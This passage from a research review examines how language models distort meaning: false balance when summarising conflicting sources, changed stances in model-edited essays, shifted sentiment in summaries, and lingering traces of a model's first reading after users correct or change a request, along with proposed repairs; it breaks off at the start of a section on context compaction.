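A summary can also create false balance by inventing a way for both sources to be right. One web page wrongly gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, which actually ended that day. A model wrote that the season "premiered" on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May, as if these were separate events, which made the incorrect date look correct.

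Telling a model to look for conflict can make false balance more likely. In the original experiment, having the model predict the type of conflict first led to about 43 more suitable answers on live disputes and about 6 fewer on questions without conflict. The gains outweighed the losses on this set of questions, which was chosen to include many conflicts. But if these rates held elsewhere and both mistakes mattered equally, the losses would outweigh the gains once settled questions outnumbered live disputes by more than ten to one. This ratio is only a rough guide, because a difference of six answers could easily be chance.

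The newer study suggests that the risk remains. For each of 96 questions, Khatri and colleagues altered one result in a set of search results so that it gave a false answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash reported misinformation in 52% of the altered sets and no conflict in 28%. It also reported some kind of conflict in 25% of the unaltered sets, where the experts had found none.

Tests can encourage false balance too. ConflictScore treats every source as equally reliable, so a report that firmly states a correct fact gets a worse score if an unreliable page contradicts it. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt for judging search systems that counts significantly different numbers or dates as a substantive conflict, and treats ignoring such a conflict as an error called "source blending". A judge that followed this prompt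 strictly might mark down an answer that uses the latest figure without mentioning the old ones, although Cattan and colleagues allow such answers.

Counting sources is not a reliable way for a model to decide which conflicts to resolve. Liu and colleagues showed models the conflicts found in their draft answers to multiple-choice questions and asked them to answer again. This usually helped. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed only 5 of 171 correct answers to wrong ones. But one model that had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum, not chewing it, changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages described chewing as illegal too. A merging rule based on the lowest total distance would make the same mistake whenever most sources were wrong or out of date.

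A model can correctly identify a dispute and still give a falsely balanced summary of it. Cattan and colleagues give "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" as an example of a question with contradictory research findings, for which a model should summarise both sides neutrally. If large trials supported one answer and a few small ones supported the other, two equally long and confident paragraphs would meet that requirement but misrepresent the evidence. The model would also have to describe the evidence on each side, which the benchmark does not test.

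## Authors' positions changed by model editing and summarising

False balance can also affect a text by one person. If an essay argues for banning cars from a city and a model's version weighs both sides without deciding, the writer's position is lost. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, looked for such changes in essays that people wrote with a model's help and in essays that models edited. Editing is a useful comparison for summarising because it doesn't require shortening the text, so lack of space can't explain a changed position.

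### Essays written with a model's help

Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States and asked each to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked.

An eight-person pilot had shown that people with access to the model varied widely in how they used it, so Abdulhai and colleagues split the 55 participants with access into two groups. They classed 28 as light users, who reported that the model had written less than 40% of their text and whose chat records were consistent with this. The other 27 were heavy users. The researchers assigned access at random, but participants chose how heavily to use the model.

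GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without a model. This is a relative increase, so the share could have risen from 20% to 34%, or from 40% to 68%. The paper's introduction refers to "a 70% change in the argumentative stance of essays", but the figure doesn't mean that 70% of the essays were neutral or that 70% of the writers abandoned a position.

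The published test result allows a rough estimate of the actual shares. If the test compared neutral essays with all the others, its result is consistent with about 42% of the control group and 71% of heavy users writing neutral essays. By that estimate, 19 of the 27 heavy users wrote neutral essays, compared with 11 expected at the control group's rate, so the whole effect would be about eight essays.

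The model may not have caused the difference, because people chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money might be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but the published test compares only the heavy users with the control group.

Abdulhai and colleagues infer that the heavy users' essays fail to convey the users' actual opinions. But the questionnaire before the task asked about AI and writing habits, not about money and happiness, so there is no record of earlier opinions to compare with the essays. "It depends" is also a natural answer to the essay question. One light user pasted in a draft arguing that joy needs no money but that people with money worries rarely have room for it. The paper labels the finished essay neutral, but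 that neutrality was clearly in the writer's own draft.

Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than the control group did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. A company that measured only satisfaction would not learn that its users thought the writing sounded much less like them.

### The students' own revisions as a comparison

The second study started from finished drafts, so there was a record of what each writer had argued. Abdulhai and colleagues used an existing collection of essays by 86 university students, written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student wrote a draft for or against self-driving cars, received expert feedback, and revised the draft. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku) then revised the same drafts using the same feedback.

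The student's revision is a good indication of what would have happened without the model. Feedback that a claim has no evidence, for instance, can legitimately change an argument, so a difference between the draft and the model's version proves little by itself. But the student worked from the same draft and feedback, so if the model's version changes the argument much more, the feedback alone can't explain the extra change.

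The students knew what they had meant, whereas the models had to infer it, as a human editor would, so the comparison can't show that a human editor would have done better than a model. A smaller change isn't always an improvement, because a student may ignore good advice that a model follows. The measures don't show how well either revision used the feedback.

### How far the essays moved

To measure how revision changed meaning, Abdulhai and colleagues converted each draft and revision into an embedding, a numerical representation of the text, and compared their positions. The students' revisions shifted the drafts a short way in many directions, while the models' revisions shifted them further, mostly in the same direction, into a region that contained no human essay.

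A second measure compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, with 0 meaning no difference. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude, which changed the essays least of the three models, averaged 0.476 when given a general instruction to revise. GPT-5 mini scored nearly three times as high as the students.

Neither measure detects a changed position, because an embedding reflects topic and style as well as claims. "The city should ban cars" and "The city should not ban cars" are likely to have similar embeddings, while a formal rewrite of the first sentence that makes the same argument could have a more distant one. The movement shows that the models rewrote heavily and made the essays more alike, but not how many essays changed position.

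### The prompts for minimal edits

The paper's most striking claim is that the models made large changes even when instructed to make minimal edits or correct grammar. The wording of the prompts weakens this claim. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the "minimal" condition as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt was "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count", which is an instruction to rewrite everything. Claude changed vocabulary more under this prompt (0.570) than under the general one.

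The grammar prompt was closer to a real request for light editing, though its wording was to revise "for grammar", which didn't limit the model to grammar changes. Without feedback, it produced small shifts. Measured with one embedding, GPT-5 mini's essays moved by 0.051 under the grammar prompt, 0.240 under the "minimal" prompt and 0.361 when the model was asked to expand the essay. Gemini's essays moved by 0.039 under the grammar prompt and 0.347 under the "minimal" prompt.

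Adding the expert's feedback to the grammar prompt roughly tripled the shift measured with another embedding, from 0.013 to 0.042 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.012 to 0.033 for Gemini. A larger shift would be expected if the models acted on the feedback, which covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording. A user who attaches comments about the argument but asks for grammar corrections has given conflicting instructions. The models may have handled the conflict badly, but this is a different failure from rewriting an argument unprompted.

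### Two changed arguments

Published examples are better evidence of changed positions than the averages. In one draft, a student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Asked for a grammar edit, Claude changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which supports the opposite conclusion, but still concluded that America isn't ready. Claude also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country should wait until it can introduce the cars efficiently, which turns a doubt about the technology into an objection about timing.

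The change is a very clear case of a model altering what an author meant. No sensible feedback would ask for it, and the passage was only two sentences long, so lack of space doesn't explain it either.

In the other example, a student listed four arguments for self-driving cars and four against, then decided that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini kept all four benefits but replaced the objections with a remark that the technology is imperfect and will need development and regulation. The edited essay still favours self-driving cars, but it no longer shows the objections the student had weighed.

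Abdulhai and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples can't show how common it is. They say that models frequently changed writers' conclusions but don't report how many edited essays changed stance. Someone could count these fairly easily by asking people to label the stance of each draft, student revision and model revision without telling them which was which.

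The paper also examines professional writing. For each of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, Abdulhai and colleagues compared a review that a detection tool classed as human-written with one it classed as model-written. On a scale from 0 to 10, the model-written reviews averaged 4.43 and the human-written ones 4.13. The gap is 0.3 points, though the abstract calls it "a full point". Nobody knows what scores the reviewers who used a model would have given without it, so this comparison lacks a counterfactual like the students' revisions.

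### Changed sentiment in summaries

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) report in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that models changed the sentiment of the source in 26.42% of cases when summarising. The models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o mini labelled the tone of each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral, and any difference between the two labels counted as a change.

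UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* lists the six models. Phi-3-mini, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B are small, with three or four billion parameters. The others are Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-27B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the study appeared. None is nearly as capable as the strongest systems of 2026.

The newer models in this group did not do better than the older ones. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only four of the models and gave an average of 21.86%. The average rose because Alessa and colleagues added Qwen3 and Gemma 3 at a peer reviewer's request. Qwen3 changed the sentiment of 46% of the interviews and Gemma 3 changed 42%, while the four older models changed 22 to 26%.

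The earlier version also breaks down the changes by direction. The table averages the results for the four older models.

| Change in sentiment | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative to neutral | 13.0% | 14.7% |
| Neutral to positive or negative | 10.4% | 2.7% |
| Positive to negative, or the reverse | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| All changes | 23.8% | 20.0% |

Complete reversals were rare. Most changes in the product reviews made the tone neutral, usually by making a positive review less enthusiastic. The interviews moved toward neutral and away from it almost equally often. Because the table gives shares of all summaries, rather than of summaries of neutral texts, it doesn't show how likely a neutral text was to change.

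### Errors in the labels

Labelling errors probably account for part of the 26.42%. Alessa and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini for the labelling because it had matched customers' star ratings in 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, about 15% of faithful summaries would appear to have changed. The real share of such false changes is likely to be lower, since a review and its summary will often be hard to label in the same way. But the check covered only original Amazon reviews, and the model may well be less accurate on summaries or interviews.

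In the paper's example, a customer praised a tablet's price, apps and speed, complained about its storage and battery, and ended by saying they were disappointed and would return it. The judge labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary negative. The summary mentioned some of the praise, listed the problems and kept the decision to return the tablet. It gave the praise less room than the review did, but "negative" reasonably describes a review by someone who is returning the product, so the error may lie more in the review's neutral label than in the summary.

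Alessa and colleagues also didn't compare models with human summarisers. One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed out that human summarisers change emphasis and tone too, and the researchers agreed that their results can't show whether models are worse. The essay study does compare models with human writers, but it doesn't count changed positions in the edited essays.

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 repairs for the problems they studied, but had little success in preserving sentiment. For product reviews summarised by Llama-3-8B, the best repair lowered the rate of changed sentiment only from 14.5% to 13.6%. It made negative words less likely, which seems a risky way to protect critical reviews. A prompt telling the model not to alter the sentiment raised the rate to 15.2% for product reviews and lowered it from 21.9% to 21.0% for interviews.

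### Effects on readers' decisions

Alessa and colleagues tested whether such changes matter by having 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or model-written summaries of those reviews, then decide whether they would buy the products. People who read the summaries chose to buy in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

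The published abstract says people were "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, they were about 62% more likely. More importantly, the experiment used only summaries that had turned a negative or neutral review positive, and UC San Diego adds that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes. The university's article still opens by saying, without that restriction, that customers are more likely to buy after reading a chatbot's summary. Peters and Chin-Yee found the same kind of broadening in summaries of medical research.

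For the four older models, only about 4% of product-review summaries became positive in this way. About 10% changed from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy, though nobody tested that. The experiment is good evidence that a badly distorted summary can change a decision, but it can't show that summaries increase sales overall.

### Neutral stance and neutral tone

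The neutral essays and the neutral product reviews show different effects, the first on stance and the second on sentiment. Stance is the side someone takes on a question, while sentiment is how favourable the language sounds. In the library example, "Closing at six keeps everyone safe" sounds positive but opposes late opening. An interview about a flood can sound bleak without taking any side.

Tone and verdict are hard to separate in product reviews, because calling a headset excellent expresses both. The shift from positive to neutral in those summaries is therefore the nearest parallel to the neutral essays on money. The other results don't fit a general pull towards neutrality. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, edited essays moved towards supporting self-driving cars, not towards the middle. Given a general instruction to revise, the models also used 37 to 54% more positive words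 and 24 to 38% more negative ones, while the students' own revisions changed both very little. Many neutral interviews became negative when summarised.

Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that preference training may reward text that most readers find convincing, regardless of what the writer meant. That could produce a balanced essay on one topic and an enthusiastic one on another, but they did not test this explanation.

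### What editing shows about summaries

Summarising both rewrites and shortens a text, and the editing study helps to separate the two effects. Its mislabelled "minimal" prompt asked for a complete rewrite at about the same length, and the resulting shifts were five to nine times as large as those from the grammar prompt without feedback. Rewriting alone can therefore change a text substantially, so letting a model write a longer summary may not be enough to protect the author's position. How much of the change affects that position, and how much is only style, remains unknown.

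Researchers could test directly whether rewriting or lack of space changes writers' positions. They could have a model rewrite the same essays at full length, half length and a tenth of the length, then ask each writer whether the conclusion and main reasons were still theirs. Rewriting would be the cause if positions changed as often at full length as at a tenth, but lack of space would be the better explanation if they changed mainly in the shortest versions.

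## Corrections that do not remove the model's first reading

The students in the editing study could not object to what the models made of their drafts. In a conversation a user can object, but the model may accept the correction and still keep its original interpretation. The librarian's summary ignored her correction altogether, which is easy to spot. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines a less obvious failure, where the answer contains both the correction and traces of the old interpretation.

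In their opening example, which is invented, a user asks for help polishing a memo "for tomorrow's review". The model interprets this as a board meeting and writes for executives, with strategic framing and an optimistic tone. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem and that the memo has to explain why a rollout failed. The model acknowledges the correction and adds root causes and preventive steps, but the memo still presents the failure as a chance to learn and stays vague about the operational details.

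The board meeting was the model's *first reading*, its interpretation before the user clarified the request. The traces of that reading in the finished memo are *residue*, which Lin and colleagues call contamination.

### Forgetting and failing to discard

The memo contains all the new information from the correction, including the root causes and the preventive steps, so a check of what the model retained would miss the fault. The fault is that the model also kept material that only made sense for a board. This differs from forgetting a correction, where the new information is missing from the answer. Forgetting can happen in a very long conversation, or when a summary that replaces the conversation omits the correction. More memory wouldn't help with the memo, because the correction was short, recent and still in the context window.

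To measure this, Lin and colleagues generated 290 short dialogues about writing, planning and coding. Each began with an ambiguous request, such as one for a text with no stated audience or a function with unspecified inputs, and a later message clarified it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two Google models from 2025, wrote the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged whether each answer met the clarified request and how much residue it contained.

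The models did worse when the clarification came after the ambiguous request, which shouldn't happen if they treated it as a full replacement for their first reading. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of cases when the clarified information came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Pro followed the request's explicit constraints equally often in both orders (about 74%), and Flash did so only about four points less often with the ambiguous request first. This fits the memo example, where the model added everything the user asked for but the memo as a whole was still wrong.

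Lin and colleagues concede that such order effects can overlap with recency bias, a tendency to give the latest text the most weight. By itself, this bias should have helped when the ambiguous request came first, because the clarification was then more recent. But order could matter in other ways, for instance if some details of the task ended up further back. Residue scores did not rise consistently in both models when the ambiguous request came first, so the lower success rates may have causes other than residue.

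Another weakness is that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also one of the tested models, so it might miss traces of a reading that it would have adopted itself. It did not obviously favour itself, though, since it gave Flash higher success rates than its own in both orders.

### Residue in writing, plans and code

The results differed more between types of task than between orders. The table covers dialogues in which the ambiguous request came first.

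| Task | Success | Mean residue score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 |

According to Lin and colleagues, code is the most vulnerable to a mistaken first reading because an early assumption shapes its structure. A wrong assumption about the input affects the function's definition, the data format and the order of the steps, whereas a paragraph that addresses the wrong audience can be rewritten. In coding, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of cases and changed their approach in 86.4%. In writing, they acknowledged it in 84.0% and changed their approach in 94.3%, so an acknowledgement is a poor guide to whether a model has revised its work.

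Lin and colleagues don't define the scale of the residue score, but they report how many answers scored 2 or more, which suggests whole numbers starting from 0. If so, a mean of 0.256 implies that at most about a quarter of the coding answers contained any residue. About three quarters of the coding answers failed, so roughly half of all coding answers must have failed without any residue that the judge detected. Some of these could have residue in the structure of the code, which the researchers say is especially hard to measure. Even so, the low success rates don't measure how often models hold on to a first reading.

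### Summaries, fresh starts and questions

Lin and colleagues also tried several ways of keeping track of a conversation. Replacing the history with a summary raised the success rate from 43.2% to 48.7%, but also the mean residue score from 0.177 to 0.228. A developer who measured only success would choose the summaries and miss the increase in residue.

In a separate analysis, 62.5% of the summaries presented an ambiguity as settled before the user had settled it, which helps to explain the increase. This resembles dropping "possible" from a clinical note, except that the uncertainty is about what the user wants. Only 5% of the summaries showed signs of the wrong reading, so most had dropped the uncertainty without visibly adopting that reading.

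Other forms of note-taking did worse. Keeping a single explicit record of the current task raised the residue score to 0.295, and keeping a list of several possible readings raised it to 1.029. Lin and colleagues suggest that a list helps only if the model also removes readings that the user rules out.

Telling the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request raised success from 17.5% to 27.5% and reduced the measured residue from 0.100 to zero. The percentages are consistent with 40 dialogues per condition, which would make the gain four successes.

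The most promising results came from preventing a first reading. When the model answered immediately, it committed to a wrong reading in 40% of cases. Listing its assumptions before answering reduced that rate to 27.3%. Asking a question first reduced it to zero but left some residue. A two-phase method, in which the model settled the open questions and then wrote the answer afresh, left no residue. These figures could come from as few as ten or eleven answers per method, and Lin and colleagues present them as a check on their explanation, not as a general remedy. Asking first also adds an extra exchange for the user, which is annoying if the model would have guessed correctly.

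### What a premature summary does to later evidence

Lin and colleagues describe the problem using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. With two hypotheses, the new odds of the first against the second are the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under the first as under the second.

Suppose the memo is equally likely to be for a postmortem or a board meeting. The user then adds, "Put the timeline of the outage near the top". If someone preparing a postmortem is 19 times as likely to say this as someone preparing for a board meeting, the odds in favour of a postmortem go from 1:1 to 19:1, a probability of 95%.

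Now suppose a summary describing the text as a "memo for the board meeting" had replaced the conversation before this message arrived. A model that relied on the summary might give a 99% probability that the text was for the board meeting. The same message would then raise the odds of a postmortem from 1:99 to 19:99, or about 16%. The model would probably add the timeline and keep writing for the board.

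| | Without the summary | With the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Postmortem before the message | 50% | 1% |
| Odds before the message | 1:1 | 1:99 |
| Odds after the message | 19:1 | 19:99 |
| Postmortem after the message | 95% | 16% |

The 99% came from the summary, which left out that the question was open. Nothing the user wrote justified it. To bring the probability that the user is preparing a postmortem back to 95%, the user would have to write something 1,881 times more likely to come from someone preparing a postmortem than from someone who isn't.

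The argument is convincing for hints like the one about the timeline, but less convincing for outright corrections. Someone preparing for a board meeting would almost never write, "This is for a postmortem, not a board meeting." If that sentence is 10,000 times more likely to come from someone preparing a postmortem, it raises the probability of a postmortem from 1% to 99%. A model that followed Bayes' rule would abandon the assumption of a board meeting even after the bad summary.

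Yet Lin and colleagues report that traces of the first reading remain after explicit corrections, so a strong initial belief can't be the whole explanation. A more likely explanation is what they call patching, in which the model changes parts of its existing answer but keeps the structure. They infer the models' beliefs from the answers and don't measure internal probabilities, so the Bayesian account is best understood as an analogy.

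### Changes of mind in Intent-Eval

Models do worse in conversations even if nobody corrects anything. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that 15 models performed 39% worse on average when a simulated user revealed a task in pieces instead of stating it in one message. They traced the drop to early errors about what the user wanted, which stayed in the models' messages and influenced later replies.

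In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted 414 of these tasks to study what happens when users change their minds. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, covers school maths, code, database queries and calls to software tools. In one maths task, a chef buys four 50-pound bags of onions at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to work out the cost. The user gives these facts one at a time, and once the user has given the number of bags, the dialogue continues in one of four ways. Programs check the final answers, so the weaknesses of model judges don't affect the scores. The table shows mean accuracy for eight models.

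| Condition | What the user does | Correct answer | Accuracy on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Goes on to the next fact | $300 | 55.4% |
| Neutral clarification | Asks two questions about the role of the number of bags | $300 | 51.0% |
| Accepted change | Proposes 2 bags and confirms the change | $150 | 49.9% |
| Rejected change | Proposes 2 bags and withdraws the proposal | $300 | 47.4% |

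The same models scored 91.7% when they received the whole original task in one message. Spreading the task over several messages lowered the score by 36 points, far more than any change of mind did. Adding two neutral questions lowered it by another 4.4 points. Scores were only 1.1 points lower with an accepted change than with the neutral questions, and 3.6 points lower with a rejected change.

The results also varied widely by type of task, which the averages don't show. The published results for each model imply that the neutral questions lowered accuracy by 12 points in coding and made no overall difference in database queries. Claude Sonnet 5's coding score fell from 88% to 58%. Across all tasks, however, it scored 61% when undisturbed, 62% after an accepted change and 58% after a rejected one. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 63%, 60% and 54% in the same conditions.

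Rejected changes caused the largest drop, which doesn't fit the idea that models keep their first reading. In those dialogues the first reading is correct, because the chef still buys 4 bags, so a model that kept it would get the right answer. Chen and colleagues propose instead that models treat everything mentioned in the conversation as still in effect. That would cover both old requirements and proposals the user has withdrawn. It might also explain why listing several readings produced so much residue for Lin and colleagues.

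In one published error, Claude Sonnet 5 keeps its first reading after a correction. The user changes a car payment from 20% to 21% of a salary and confirms the change, but the model still calculates with 20%. GPT-5.6 Luna makes the opposite error in another published example, where the user suggests raising someone's pay per task from $0.80 to $0.90 and then rejects the idea, but the model calculates with $0.90.

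Chen and colleagues looked for such content in answers that became wrong after a change, using the eight models and two more. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection, and the replaced requirement appeared in 31.0% of those after an accepted change. These figures don't show that the old content caused the errors. The check covered explanations and code comments as well as calculations, so an answer that mentioned a rejected proposal only to dismiss it could count. The paper also doesn't give the rate at which the same content appears in correct answers, which would be a useful comparison.

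The most informative control puts the proposed change and the decision to accept or reject it in the same message as the rest of the task, so the model has no earlier answer of its own to influence it. Compared with a direct statement of the same task, a rejected change still lowered accuracy by 7.5 points and an accepted one by 5.7. The drops in the dialogues were similar, at 8.1 and 5.6 points. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having two conflicting values in the text, regardless of who wrote them.

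Accuracy fell further when there were more changes of mind. Across four models and 372 tasks, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 20.8 points, while the same number of extra messages containing neutral questions lowered it by 8.1 points.

### Holding on and giving in

Some models keep wrong answers when a user questions them, while others abandon correct ones. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) tested five models on about 5,100 maths problems, half of them unsolvable. After each answer, they asked whether the model was sure, asked whether that answer was correct, or suggested 36, which was always wrong.

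On the solvable problems, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers but also kept more than 70% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62 to 70% of its wrong answers but gave up 31 to 43% of its correct ones.

None of these challenges contained a true correction, so a model that kept its answer had not ignored new facts. The models are also older than most of those in Intent-Eval. But the results are a reason not to fix the problem simply by making models change their answers more readily. That might help GPT-4o but would probably make the DeepSeek model worse.

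### Training on the complete request

Chen and colleagues tried to train models to follow the instructions still in effect. They used two copies of the same model. One stayed fixed and saw the whole task in a single message that already reflected the user's decision. The other saw the full dialogue and wrote an answer. At each step of that answer, training shifted its next-word probabilities towards those of the fixed copy.

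Across four fairly small models, this raised mean accuracy from 40.3% to 51.1%. Ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers, reached 47.4%. The table shows where the gains occurred.

| Condition | Before training | Fine-tuning | Two-copy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 46.1% | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| Neutral clarification | 42.7% | 51.8% | 55.6% |
| Accepted change | 41.0% | 43.0% | 50.9% |
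| Rejected change | 31.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

The gain was largest in the undisturbed dialogues, where there was nothing to discard, and smallest after rejected changes, where the new method did no better than fine-tuning. The gap between those two conditions widened from about 15 points to 21. Training seems mainly to have taught the models to assemble a task from scattered pieces. It clearly helped after accepted changes too, but it did much less to stop withdrawn proposals from influencing the answer.

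### Removing the model's own messages

A simpler repair follows from Laban and colleagues' finding. If a model's early mistakes persist because they stay in its own messages, one can delete those messages and keep the user's. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* Four models, including GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply using either the full history or a reduced version, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

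Huang and colleagues found that keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly. Replacing each of the model's messages with a one-sentence summary worked best, and the replies were often better than those written from the full history. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, whose summaries increased residue, but Huang and colleagues summarised only the model's messages and left the user's corrections word for word. They also measured overall quality, and even in the experiments at Meta the summaries improved overall success.

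Their conversations give a rough idea of how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 14% for carrying over something unhelpful from an earlier reply. The most common type, at about 5% of all replies, was continuing with an earlier approach despite a new instruction. In a typical case of carry-over, a user had code for one plotting method and asked for a different one. The model wrote the new code but kept a setting from the old method, which introduced a bug.

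To test whether the length of the history caused the problem, Huang and colleagues replaced the model's earlier messages with unrelated text of the same length. None of the 96 flagged replies they retested showed the problem again. This result was almost certain, because a model can't carry over a setting from a message that has been removed, but it does show that length alone was not responsible.

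*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* describes a more elaborate repair called AC3. A separate model, the analyser, writes a specification of what the user wants, using only the user's messages, and then compares the assistant's work with it. If the analyser finds a problem, the version called Reset replaces the conversation with the specification and a restatement of whatever the analyser judged correct.

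On all 107 database tasks from the collection by Laban and colleagues, the assistant scored 56.1% with the full history, 69.2% with its own messages deleted and 75.7% with Reset. A model that only summarised the history scored 53.3% in one run and 47.7% in another. The researchers told it to preserve the content and did not ask it to look for errors, and it flagged none in 340 summaries. Such a summary can be faithful and still pass on a misunderstanding, because the misunderstanding is in the history.

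The researchers also found that the analyser could adopt the assistant's mistakes. When they let it read the assistant's messages while it wrote the specification, accuracy fell sharply.

| | Maths | Code | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no analyser | 60% | 16% | 4% |
| Analyser reads only the user's messages | 80% | 53% | 32% |
| Analyser also reads the assistant's messages | 40% | 11% | 8% |

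In maths and code, using an analyser with access to everything gave worse results than using no analyser. In a related test, instructions to rely only on what the user had stated did not close the gap. Each figure comes from a single run on 19 to 25 tasks that the assistant usually failed, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain, but their direction was the same in all three subjects. This matters for compaction because a model that summarises its own conversation normally reads all its earlier messages.

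### When deletion fails

Deleting the model's messages works only if the user's messages contain everything needed for the next reply. The tasks from Laban and colleagues meet this condition because each one started as a complete question. But when a user writes "sharpen sentence 2" about a draft that exists only in the model's earlier reply, deleting that reply also deletes the draft.

Deleting the model's own messages fails completely when the model has been using tools. In a simulated help desk for a telephone company, an assistant has to run checks on a customer's account, and the results appear only in its own messages. Three models solved 68 to 79% of the cases with the full history but none with their messages deleted, because they kept repeating checks they had already made. The best version of AC3 solved 58 to 72%, but AC3 never did better than the full history.

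AC3 also discards far more than the mistakes. In one test, the researchers measured whether passages in the assistant's messages helped or harmed the final answer. Reset kept only 5 of the 66 passages they could check, none of them helpful. Its gains come from restating the user's request clearly, not from separating good material from bad. On real conversations, GPT-5-mini strongly preferred AC3's replies to those written after plain deletion. But when three other models rejudged one set of replies, all three preferred plain deletion.

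*Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes a more selective method, called Loci, which looks for the particular inference that went wrong. Suppose a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant records the opposite, and the user rejects the flight it proposes. Loci considers every flight the user might have wanted and calculates the probability that each recorded requirement ruled out the right one. It deletes a requirement that looks almost certainly wrong and, if the case is less clear, asks the user to confirm it.

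In conversations across four domains, Loci needed 46 to 79% fewer extra exchanges than the best alternative to recover from a failure. But it requires a list of possible answers and a record of requirements that each answer either meets or doesn't. Flights suit this well, whereas there is no such list of everything a person might have meant by an opinion.

A user can also remove the model's first reading by starting a new conversation with the complete, corrected request. In Intent-Eval, models answered 90.9% of the changed tasks correctly when given the request in this form, compared with 49.9% when the change came up in a dialogue. But the user has to know everything the request should contain, and people often work that out only during the conversation.

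### From requirements to opinions

Some users suspect that when a model synthesizes a discussion, it recasts their opinion in the terms it used earlier, even after they have objected to those terms. Suppose a model describes Dana's objection to late opening as a safety concern. She replies, "It isn't about safety. I don't think one person should have to do the whole job of closing." The model then writes in its final synthesis, "Dana has safety concerns about one person doing the whole job of closing." This sentence presents her correction as a detail of the view she rejected, but it would probably pass a check for whether the correction was retained.

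The best support for this worry comes from AC3's analyser, which wrote down what the user wanted, a task close to summarising a person's position. It did this worse when its input showed how the assistant had interpreted the request. The memo example describes the same pattern, and the replies that Huang and colleagues flagged show that something like it happens in real conversations.

Most tasks in these experiments differ from opinions, though, because they had answers that a program could check, such as a price or a database query. The analyser's mistakes showed up as wrong answers, not as changes of wording. The writing tasks by Lin and colleagues are the closest to opinions, and they had the least residue and the highest success rate. Either models revise prose more easily than code, or residue in prose is harder for a judge to detect. Intent-Eval offers little support, because the unwanted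 content in its dialogues came from the user's own proposals, not from how the model described them.

A direct test would need people to explain views they actually hold, read the model's restatements and correct any errors. For each person, the model would then write two syntheses, one with its restatement in the context window and one without. If people who didn't know which was which recognised their view more often in the version written without the restatement, the model's earlier wording would be the likely cause of the difference. The test should include people whose views the model had restated correctly, since removing a good restatement could make the synthesis worse.

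Users can try a rough version of this by pasting only their own messages into a new conversation, asking for the synthesis again and comparing the two syntheses. This works best for people who stated their views in full. If someone mostly wrote things like "I agree with your second point", the new conversation would not include the point they agreed with.

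## User instructions lost when a conversation is replaced by a summary

In compaction, the model selects what to keep from the conversation, whereas users who paste their own messages into a new conversation make that choice themselves. This mostly affects *agents*, programs that call a language model repeatedly and carry out the actions it requests, such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent can work for hours on one request, and its context window fills up with file contents and search results, while the user's instructions may be far back at the beginning.

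### How compaction works

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) trace the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

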